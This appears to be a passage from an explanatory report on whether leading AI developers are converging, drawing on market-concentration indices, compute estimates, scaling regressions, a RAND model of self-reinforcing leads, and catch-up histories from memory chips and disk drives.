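Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures how concentrated each step of the supply chain is, using an index that competition authorities apply to mergers. The index adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, *s*, and multiplies by 10,000:

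$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

Four equal suppliers give 2,500 and a monopoly gives 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Step | Largest suppliers | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | The largest provider has 19% | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies have 63% | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | Three companies have 74% | 2,030 |
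| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | The largest of three makers has about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins chip and memory | TSMC has 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML has 100% | About 10,000 |

One company also sells about 86% of AI chips. Google and Amazon design their own, so they depend less on that company, but no less on the memory makers or TSMC.

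These figures show that developers face the same shortages, but not that they get equal shares of the supply. A monopoly supplier can favour one customer, and American export controls keep the best chips from Chinese companies.

### Power, money and training data

Akimitsu treats electricity differently, because the limit is a queue for grid connections rather than a dominant supplier. A typical new American power plant waits about five years to connect, compared with under two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years. A developer that needs capacity sooner has to rent it from someone who already has a data centre, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

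Much of the money and hardware belongs to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware, and both rent chips from Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave.

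Training data could also hold everyone back, because all developers can collect much the same public text. A scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 separates a model's size *N* from the amount of training text *D*:

$$L = F + \gamma_N N^{-\theta_N} + \gamma_D D^{-\theta_D}$$

*F* is the loss that always remains, and the Greek letters are constants. If two companies have the same text, the last term is the same for both. Suppose the term for size is 0.05 for the leader and 0.10 for the follower. The leader's loss is then 0.05 lower than the follower's, and even an infinitely large model would make it only 0.10 lower.

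The shared limit on data has probably weakened, because developers now also rely on artificial training data and reinforcement learning. They also differ in the text they license and in what they learn from their users, but few publish enough to show how large those differences are.

### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested how much of a model's performance comes from training compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted this equation:

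$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On the right, *c* is training compute, the period effect *δ* captures methods that the whole field shares, and the company effect *ν* captures a developer's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remainder, *ε*, is specific to the individual model.

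The estimate for *β*<sub>c</sub> is 0.79, so ten times as much compute would lift a model from 50% to 69%. Any other effect can be converted into the amount of extra compute that would do the same job. For shared methods, the formula is

$$M = 10^{\,\delta_t/\beta_c} = 10^{\,0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

By late 2024, in other words, shared progress was worth 7.5 times as much compute as in early 2023.

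Compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and shared methods explain about 7%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18% to company effects, though this share reaches 34% when they split the major developers' models by size. Nearly half the variation in the full sample is specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times as much compute to match a model at the 90th percentile.

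Compute matters much more at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to it. They mainly compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the earliest period, which scored 30.2%, with GPT-4.5, the best of the latest period, which scored 84.6%. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5. The roughly 5,000-fold growth in compute would have raised it by 2.9 on its own. Shared methods added 0.7 and company effects 0.3, but GPT-4.5's inefficient use of compute subtracted 1.3.

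That comparison is between the best models of two different periods, so it explains why the frontier rose, but not why OpenAI was ahead of Google or behind it at any one time. The company effects are more relevant to comparing rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are estimated to be 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the margins of error are so wide that the true advantage could be zero.

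The finding that compute dominates also relies on a rough estimate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute GPT-4.5 took, so Mertens and colleagues use an outside website's figures, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. That is eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, which came out five months later. If the true figure were a tenth as large and the rest of the equation stayed the same, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient. However, when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any of the website's estimates, compute remained the main driver.

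Compute also seems to have less effect among big models. For the larger half of the major developers' models, the coefficient is 0.47 instead of 0.79. At that rate, a 5,000-fold increase in compute would explain about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, or roughly 70%.

Below the frontier, methods matter more. Among major developers, the compute needed to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with company effects and shared methods contributing about equally. That figure somewhat overstates the trend because the comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model it had already trained. The compute figure for Minitron covers only the final stage.

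The study is weak evidence about 2026 because its data end in March 2025 and come mainly from one benchmark. When Mertens and colleagues checked their results on a mathematics test, shared methods accounted for a factor of 11 instead of 7.5, and the spread within companies was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. They left out reasoning models such as o1 because they had no data on the compute a model uses while answering. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the share due to pretraining compute has probably fallen.

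### Whether the leading companies' capabilities follow their compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers had at the end of 2025. It gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. The table lists those estimates beside the developers' capability scores from the following months.

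| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Arena rating, March 2026 | ECI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1,481 | 159.4 |
| Google | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1,494 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 1,503 | 156.2 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1,335 | 155.1 |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 1,495 | — |

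The ECI ranks the four companies it covers in the same order as their computing power, although the differences are well within the margins of error. The Arena ranks the companies other than Meta in nearly the reverse order. xAI had about a third of OpenAI's computing power but was rated higher. Meta had more than xAI but was far behind until it released a new model in April, so having plenty of computing power evidently doesn't guarantee a good model.

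These differences in compute may look large, but they amount to only a few months of growth. If the leader's computing power grows by a factor of *g* each year, the follower has as much as the leader had this long ago:

$$\text{compute lag (years)} = \frac{\ln(C_{\text{leader}}/C_{\text{follower}})}{\ln g}$$

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, Google was one month behind OpenAI in computing power, Anthropic three, Meta five and xAI nine. OpenAI's ECI lead over Meta in May 2026 was equivalent to a little under four months. So the shared-limits explanation predicts roughly the right size of gap between the large American companies, even if it can't predict who will be first.

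It is harder to tell whether compute has become more equal over time. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 70% of OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in electrical power, according to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch's *Data Insights*, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute over the whole year. Comparing one late quarter with a full-year plan overstates Anthropic's relative spending, since OpenAI's spending was also rising, but the two companies do seem to have moved closer.

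Some of the causation probably runs the other way, with better models bringing in money that pays for more compute. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 in March 2024, when the company had far less compute than OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion, and in April it signed large new deals for chips.

The timing of the frontier's acceleration doesn't clearly support the explanation either. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023 and have since grown more slowly, at about 2.5 times a year in total computing power, but the ECI frontier sped up around April 2024. Developers may have taken a year to finish models that used the chips sold in 2023, or reasoning models may have caused the acceleration without any change in the supply of chips.

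### Chinese developers have much less compute

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. China's total would then be around two million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone had, and many companies have to share it.

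Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese developer has a tenth of OpenAI's computing power. If capability depended on compute alone, the formula above would put that developer 20 months behind. But scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3 was only about five months behind comparable OpenAI models. Compute grows by a factor of 1.8 in five months, so the developer would have to use its compute 5.6 times as efficiently as OpenAI to be that close.

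Part of that factor may come from how companies use their chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to run its products for around a billion users. A developer that releases open weights can leave more of that work to others. If it used all its chips for research and training, it would need 2.8 times OpenAI's efficiency instead of 5.6 times. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which these figures leave out. Distillation and the other ways of learning from a leader could account for the rest.

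Better home-grown methods might also help, but there is no sign of them in the data from Mertens and colleagues. They estimated that DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, the lowest ratio among the ten major developers in their sample, though this estimate is also uncertain.

The trend over time is a bigger problem for the explanation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled and rented chips, reports that the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power has fallen. Over roughly the same period, the lag shortened from the 14 months that DeepSeek-V2 took to match GPT-4 to about five months for Kimi K3. If compute were decisive, the lag should have grown as the Chinese share fell.

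It may still do so. Epoch AI expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese production grows. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from nearly three times now. The wider American lead of late 2026 could reflect a compute shortage in China, but it could also reflect the changes in the tests and the leaders' new models.

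### How one developer could buy its way ahead

Shared suppliers keep companies' computing power similar only while no company can outbid the others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, roughly half of what xAI had at the end of 2025. xAI planned to replace the rented capacity by expanding Colossus 2, but in the meantime much of its computing power went to a competitor with more customers.

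The leading developers can also grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world total tripled, their share would reach 40% after about two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

After that, they could grow no faster than the chip industry. Epoch calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require annual investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Limits on chips and power may therefore hold the leaders back more around 2030 than they have so far. Until then, a company whose revenue grows faster than its rivals' can buy a larger share of the chips. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that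 OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### AI systems that speed up AI research

A developer could also pull away if its models helped it build better ones. In Gan's model, the lag stays the same if both companies' research speeds up equally. But if only the leader's pace doubles, from 16 points a year to 32, the score gap in the earlier example grows from 8 points to 24 and the lag from six months to nine.

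AI is certainly doing more of the work. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was doubling about once a month in autumn 2026. At that rate it would grow more than 4,000-fold in a year, so the trend can't last long. Growth in use also doesn't measure how much faster the researchers make discoveries. METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate comes closer to measuring that, though AI assistance is only one possible cause. But when Epoch tested six recent models on its own work in November, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

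The effect on the race depends on who can use the best AI research assistants. Followers can use any model the leader sells, so a public release speeds up their work as well. A leader that keeps its strongest model for its own researchers gains more.

### When a lead becomes permanent

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the conditions under which a lead grows by itself. The competitors are two blocs of countries, not two companies. The model follows the leader's advantage in three things: the quality of its AI (Δ*x*), how widely its economy uses AI (Δ*z*), and its hardware (Δ*h*). All are differences in logarithms. Once any temporary head start has ended, they change as follows, where a dot means the change per year:

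$$\Delta\dot{x} = \lambda_x \Delta x + \beta \min(\Delta z, \Delta h)$$

$$\Delta\dot{z} = \lambda_z \Delta z + \rho\,\Delta x - \tau \max(\Delta z-\Delta h,\,0)$$

$$\Delta\dot{h} = \lambda_h \Delta h + \mu\,\Delta y$$

A negative *λ* means an advantage fades, for example because techniques spread. A positive *λ*<sub>x</sub> means better AI speeds up AI research so much that a lead in quality grows by itself. The other terms connect the three advantages. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it (*β*), better AI encourages wider use (*ρ*), and the extra income Δ*y* pays for more hardware (*μ*). The term *τ* limits the leader when it wants to use more AI than its hardware allows.

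When hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge if

$$\lambda_x+\lambda_z<0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_x\lambda_z>\beta\rho$$

Suppose *λ*<sub>x</sub> and *λ*<sub>z</sub> are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04, and the leader is equally far ahead in quality and use. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead halves about every seven years. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead doubles about every seven years. A lead can therefore become permanent even if techniques spread and AI never speeds up its own development.

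A hardware shortage doesn't rule this out. When hardware is scarce and capital adjusts quickly, the lead can still grow if

$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h+\mu)$$

The leader's income then buys the hardware that the follower can't afford, and the shortage protects the leader.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and only 20 to 24% converged. In 39 to 62%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Lengthening the head start from three months to 24 made extreme outcomes more common but barely changed the share that converged. Whether a lead lasts depends on the feedback and hardly at all on the size of the initial lead.

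The percentages depend heavily on the parameter ranges, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma draws *λ*<sub>x</sub> evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so in five-eighths of the simulations a lead in AI quality reinforces itself by assumption. Those simulations produce 96% of the 100-fold gaps. Most of the other gaps of that size arise because the leader spends its income on hardware.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself speculative. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress counts towards AI quality, and that a quarter of the gain stays with the leader. Recent software progress corresponds to a growth rate of about 1.4 a year, which gives

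$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

Using METR's factor of two for Anthropic instead of four would give 0.18, still above zero. But the calculation assumes that only the leader automates its research, and Anthropic's rivals have similar models. The units also don't match, because the calculation gives the rate at which a lead grows, whereas *λ*<sub>x</sub> is that rate per unit of lead. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

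Other assumptions also favour the leader: AI can replace human workers in every task, it works reliably, and its developers never lose control of it. The strength of each feedback is also assumed to stay constant for 20 years, so followers don't try harder as they fall further behind.

Companies probably need stronger feedback than countries do to pull away from their rivals. At the fastest rate of fading Sytsma allows, −0.30, a lead in quality halves every 2.3 years. But since 2024, rivals have typically matched OpenAI's records in about three months. If a company's lead halved every six months, *λ*<sub>x</sub> would be about −1.4. With *λ*<sub>z</sub> still at −0.2, *βρ* would have to exceed 0.28, seven times the threshold in the example above.

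The public scores of 2026 don't show any company pulling ahead in this way. The top place on the Arena changed hands, and the best models of OpenAI and Anthropic roughly tied on the ECI. But if a lead did start to reinforce itself, it would probably appear first in models that a company keeps for its own researchers, which outsiders can't measure.

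## How followers caught up in other industries

Economists have measured how quickly followers caught up in many other industries. Some of these industries resemble AI because they depend on secret know-how, expensive equipment and a rapid succession of products. In memory chips and disk drives, followers caught up while the frontier was still advancing quickly. In the wider economy, however, most companies fell further behind the best ones between 2001 and 2013.

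### How soon rivals learn of a product and copy it

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast their secrets leaked. Rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. Many industrial products take longer than 18 months to develop, so a rival could often start responding before the product went on sale.

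Copying takes further time and money. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner measured both for 48 new products from companies in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. They counted every cost from applied research to the factory and the marketing launch, and measured time from the start of the imitator's research until its version went on sale. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that, on average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

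The cost of copying varied widely, and for about half of the products it was either less than 40% or more than 90% of the cost of inventing them. For one product in seven, the imitator had to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents didn't disclose. Nobody had yet copied 14 of the products, so the innovating companies estimated what copying those would cost.

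Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs, because competitors could work out a drug's composition cheaply.

These ratios suggest that AI developers don't wait for a rival's release before they start work. Suppose a model takes a year from first research to release. A rival that starts on release day and needs 70% of that time would match it after about eight months. Since 2024, rivals have typically matched OpenAI's records within about three months. Either AI is much quicker to copy than chemicals and machinery, or the rivals had started work before OpenAI's release.

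Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, found that the biggest companies tend to hold a smaller share of the market in industries where imitation is easy, and called the relationship "surprisingly close".

Mansfield points out that companies spending heavily on their own research also adopt others' inventions quickly, because their researchers can judge and adapt a rival's work. Gan's model of AI developers treats a follower's own research and its learning from the leader as separate. If Mansfield is right, extra spending on research also speeds up learning from the leader, so a follower that spends more would close the gap faster than the model predicts.

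Competitors also enter new markets much sooner than they used to. In *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, Agarwal and Gort (2001) measured how long it took competitors to begin entering the market after the launch of each of 46 major new products. The average fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

The time a new product had the market to itself halved roughly every 23 years. If the trend had continued, a product launched in 2022 would have had ten or eleven months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and both Anthropic and Google opened rival chatbots to outside users the following March, less than four months later. A trend drawn through two averages is only a rough guide, but AI does seem fast even by this standard. Entering a market is easier than matching the leader, though, and no other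 company matched GPT-4 until March 2024.

Some of the leakage is deliberate. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who ask colleagues at competing companies for know-how that would take them too long to develop themselves. In at least one industry, and probably in many, those colleagues were willing to share it. Published research spreads more slowly by some measures. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a study of citations, found that the most common lag before one company cited another's work was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations overstate the delay, because a company can use an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it.

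These studies are evidence that knowledge leaks. They can't show whether the frontier was slowing, because an imitator copies an existing product, whatever the innovator does next. They also don't measure whether the companies shared suppliers. Histories of single industries are more useful for both questions.

### Memory chips

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, each generation of DRAM, the working memory of a computer, stored four times as much as the one before. Making it takes an expensive plant and a lot of practice. Early in a generation, as many as 90% of the chips may be faulty. An experienced manufacturer can cut that to under 10%, which makes each usable chip much cheaper.

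Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much of this experience passed between rivals. They had quarterly shipments for 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM, from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on each company's costs, so they inferred them from the market price and the company's market share, assuming that every company chose its output to maximise its own profit. In simplified form, their model is

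$$c_i = v_i\,E_i^{\,\beta}, \qquad E_i = Q_i + s\,(Q_{\text{world}} - Q_i)$$

Here *c* is a company's cost per chip, *v* is a constant that differs between companies, and *E* is the company's experience. *Q*<sub>i</sub> is the number of chips the company has made so far, and *s* is the share of its rivals' experience that it picks up. Companies learn only from their own production if *s* is 0, and just as much from their rivals' production if it is 1.

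Costs fell by about 20% each time experience doubled, which makes *β* about −0.32. The estimates of *s* averaged 0.28 for rivals in the same country and 0.32 for foreign ones, a difference too small to matter. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. But its rivals together had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had, so most of its experience came from them.

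The table applies these estimates to an illustrative case in which the industry has made 1,000 million chips of one generation and a newcomer that has made none enters with *s* at 0.3.

| Leader's share of the chips made so far | Leader's experience (millions) | Newcomer's experience (millions) | Newcomer's extra cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 47% |
| 50% | 650 | 300 | 28% |
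| 20% | 440 | 300 | 13% |

The newcomer learns the same amount in every row, but it is closer to the leader when many companies share the production, because the leader then also depends on experience leaked from other companies.

Experience is hard to separate from general technical progress, since both grow over time. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a time trend, the average learning rate barely changed, but the rate for the one-megabit generation fell from 18.4% to 1.3%. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found weaker learning in DRAM after accounting for the companies' other products.

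Experience with one generation of chips usually did little for the next. Irwin and Klenow found a sizeable benefit in only two of seven cases, so a new generation gave followers a fresh start. Seven companies without experience of the previous generation entered the market for 64K chips, while five left. Four more entered with 256K chips, and three left. Like Irwin and Klenow, Gruber (1998) found in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* that makers of EPROMs, chips that keep their data when the power is off, learned mainly from their own production but also from rivals. Their experience, however, carried over from one generation to the next, which favours established producers.

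Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM during this period, even though the frontier was not slowing. Irwin and Klenow found no sign that the Japanese companies learned faster from experience. Knowledge had reached Japan through licences from American companies, and NTT, the state telephone company, had passed chip designs and production methods to other Japanese firms. Manufacturers also bought equipment from some of the same suppliers, and better equipment could lower everyone's costs, which would look like leaked experience in the data. Leakage and shared inputs therefore probably both contributed, but nobody has measured how much each did.

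The number of competitors later shrank. Of the 32 companies in the study, only Samsung, Micron and Hyundai's successor, SK Hynix, still make DRAM on a large scale. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make processors at or near the leading edge. A leading-edge plant costs well over $10 billion, up from about $1 billion in the mid-1990s. Followers could still buy machines from the same suppliers and learn how to make the chips, but most could no longer afford a plant.

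The companies that remained could still overtake each other. Intel led in processors until the late 2010s, when long delays to its next manufacturing process let TSMC pass it. The leader did slow down in this case, but the industry as a whole kept advancing.

Anyone who measured the gaps only among the surviving companies would have seen a close race and missed those that had dropped out. In AI, too, the gap between the first and fourth developers could stay small while the cost of chips and data centres forces out the seventh and eighth.

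### Disk drives

Makers of hard disk drives competed to store more data in the same area. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that followers were more likely to innovate than the leader, even after accounting for differences in technological opportunity, access to finance and turnover among firms. The effect was weaker when there were many new entrants, or when companies made drives for their own computers.

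The forum post *Is AI like disk drives* explains the reasoning, which comes from the theory of patent races. A leader that improves its drive mostly keeps customers it already has, while a follower that overtakes it wins new ones. Suppose a better drive would raise the leader's market share from 40% to 45%, but a follower's from 10% to 40%. The follower gains six times as much market share from the same invention, so it has more reason to pay for the research.

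That incentive depends on having a realistic chance of getting ahead. Someone who had worked on such models replied to the post that companies far behind the leader tend to give up in the models. A small gap would then lead to a close race, and a large enough one to something like a monopoly, though nobody knows how large the gap would have to be.

OpenAI doesn't fit Lerner's result very well. It kept setting records on the ECI through 2024 and much of 2025, so the leader did much of the visible innovating in those years. The 2026 rankings fit better, since two former followers, Anthropic and Google, each led the Arena at some point. Developers also earn money from products below the frontier and raise funds based on expectations for future models, so a new record may matter less to a follower's income than it did in the disk drive industry.

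The disk-drive industry also provides evidence on slowing progress. In two 1992 papers, the business scholar Clayton Christensen examined the common idea that a technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it matures. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part I* found that individual components did follow such curves, but that the curves flattened at different points for different companies, with some getting far more performance out of a technology than others. Sometimes progress may have stopped because a company expected it to stop and moved its effort elsewhere.

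OpenAI's pretraining may be a similar case. It improved little for years after GPT-4 and then sped up. A developer that expects little from larger base models has less reason to keep working on them, and its results will then seem to prove it right. But OpenAI hasn't published enough about its research spending for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

According to *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992), new disk drive companies had an advantage in architectural innovation, which changes how the parts fit together, but not in improving the parts themselves. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry* reports that, from 1977 to 1997, small firms brought their own inventions to market when they opened up a new generation of drives, but licensed them to others in mature generations, where the existing leaders tended to stay ahead.

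Followers in disk drives caught up even though the industry as a whole was not slowing. Some knowledge spread between companies through licences and through employees who left to found their own. Many makers also bought heads and disks from outside suppliers, so they shared some inputs. Followers may also try harder because they have more to gain, a cause that Lerner's finding adds to the three explanations for AI.

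### How a change of technology lets latecomers overtake

In 2017 the economists Keun Lee and Franco Malerba proposed a general explanation for why industrial leadership passes from one country to another. They argued that latecomers need a "window of opportunity", which can open when a new technology appears, demand changes, or a government changes its policy. A new technology helps latecomers because it makes part of the leader's experience worthless. The leader may also be slow to adopt it because its plants, skills and customers are tied to the old technology.

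To catch up, a latecomer needs an opening, the skill and money to use it, and a leader that responds badly or too late. In mobile phones, Motorola led in the analogue era, Nokia overtook it with digital phones, and Apple and Samsung then overtook Nokia with smartphones. Many other companies had the same openings but failed to use them. In memory chips, Samsung kept investing through the slump of the mid-1980s and became the largest DRAM producer in the early 1990s.

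This kind of catch-up doesn't require the frontier to slow down, and it can happen even if few secrets leak, because the follower no longer needs to know everything the leader knows. It would explain why leaders lose their lead at particular moments, but it is less useful for explaining why the typical gap between leader and follower shrinks over many years.

In AI, the move from larger base models to reasoning models in 2024 was a change of this kind, but the existing leader, OpenAI, made it first. The account fits what followed somewhat better. DeepSeek had little of OpenAI's experience with very large models, yet it released a comparable reasoning model within months, whereas the best open-weight models had taken well over a year to match the closed models of early 2023. Lee and Malerba also studied changes that took decades, while a new training method in AI may give followers an opening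 only until the leader adopts it, possibly in its next release.

### Industries in which most companies fell behind

Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2019), in *The Best versus the Rest*, found that the productivity gap between leading companies and others widened across much of the rich world. They used company accounts from 24 countries for 1997 to 2014 and defined the frontier as the most productive 5% of companies in each industry. From 2001 to 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by about 2.8% a year at frontier companies and 0.6% at other companies. In services, the rates were 3.6% and 0.4%. Over those twelve years, the ratio of output per worker at frontier companies to that at other companies rose by about 30% in manufacturing and 47% in services.

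More machinery at the best companies doesn't explain most of this. The gap widened to a similar degree in multi-factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. Higher profit margins at the frontier accounted for less than a third of the widening in services. Andrews and colleagues then estimated how strongly a company's growth depends on its distance from the frontier:

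$$\text{follower's growth} = \delta \times \text{gap} + \gamma \times \text{frontier's growth} + \text{other factors}$$

A larger *δ* means faster catch-up. It fell by almost 30% between the late 1990s and 2010–14, mostly before the financial crisis.

*δ* has much the same role here as the rate of diffusion in Gan's model of AI developers. The lag in that model is inversely proportional to the rate of diffusion, so a 30% fall in the rate would lengthen a six-month lag to about eight and a half months.

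The OECD's *The best versus the rest*, another version of the work, offers two main reasons for slower catch-up. New technologies may depend more on know-how that companies can't easily write down or buy, and weaker competition may give lagging companies less reason to improve. The gap widened most in industries where governments had done least to open markets to competition. If retail and professional services had been reformed as extensively as telecommunications, the gap might have grown up to 50% less, though this estimate comes from a simple hypothetical calculation.

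In *Ten Facts on Declining Business Dynamism and Lessons from Endogenous Growth Theory*, Akcigit and Ates (2021) reached a similar conclusion using a theoretical model in which market leaders and followers compete to innovate. They found that weaker diffusion of knowledge from leaders to followers could explain many of the changes in the American economy at once, including more concentrated markets and fewer new companies. In the model, weaker diffusion leaves more industries with a dominant leader and changes how hard companies try to innovate once a market has one. Other causes could also have contributed to the changes in the economy.

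These results conflict with the studies of fast imitation less than they seem to. Agarwal and Gort timed the first competitors to enter, whereas Andrews and colleagues averaged over all the companies below the top 5%, so one measure can show faster catch-up while the other shows slower. Mansfield notes that even decades ago, it generally took more than ten years for all the major American companies in coal, steel, railways and brewing to start using an important new technique, although some copied it very quickly.

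Comparisons between AI developers usually look only at the best follower, so they resemble Agarwal and Gort's measure. In a typical industry, the top 5% is about 80 companies. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the leading Chinese developers would probably all belong to such a group, and the OECD's result concerns the companies below it. The leading AI developers could be close together while many other developers fall further behind each year.

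In information services, the most productive 2% of companies pulled away from the rest of the top 5% by 3.4% a year in output per worker. Businesses in this sector, such as web portals and data processing, can serve extra customers at almost no cost, so a company that gets slightly ahead can win most of the market. AI developers can also copy a finished model easily, but running it for each extra user still takes chips and electricity. Productivity also depends on revenue, and a company can earn far more than its rivals without having a much better product.

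### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI developers release new products much faster than memory chip makers did. Memory chips had product cycles of three to five years, while OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a model every 51 days on average. Rivals once needed a year to learn how a product worked, and about seven models would now come out in that time. Many secrets would be out of date before they leaked. Slow leaks can still matter for broad ideas that last through many models, such as using reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, but they can't explain how a rival matches a particular model within three months.

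A follower in AI can also reuse its equipment. The imitators Mansfield studied had to pay for new plants, and that expense was part of the 65%. A data centre can train almost any kind of language model, so a developer that already has enough chips can switch to a rival's method without building anything. This makes copying cheaper for large followers, while a company without chips faces a barrier more like the one that reduced the number of chipmakers.

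Competitors can also learn more from a language model than they could from a memory chip. They could take a chip apart to study its circuits, but this didn't show them how its maker had learned to produce fewer faulty ones. A language model's answers contain some of its skill, which makes distillation possible. An AI company may therefore pick up a much larger share of a rival's experience than the 0.3 that Irwin and Klenow estimated. The leader can also change this share more easily, because an AI developer can restrict access to its model, while a chipmaker couldn't control what happened to its chips after a sale.

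Finally, AI models help build their successors, and a developer can keep its best model to itself. Engineers also use computers to design new chips, but any chipmaker can buy those computers. In DRAM, a company could miss a generation and enter the next with only a modest handicap, because experience with the old generation helped so little with the new one. An AI developer that misses a generation may lack the tools its rivals are using to build the next one, unless they sell it access.

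## How models of races link closeness to safety

The main worry about convergence is that a developer with rivals close behind will cut back on safety to stay in front. Economists and AI researchers have studied this with mathematical models that specify what the competitors want, know and can do. They then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing its own choice alone. In some models a small gap makes a race more dangerous, but in others it helps the competitors stop.

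### How hard close rivals try

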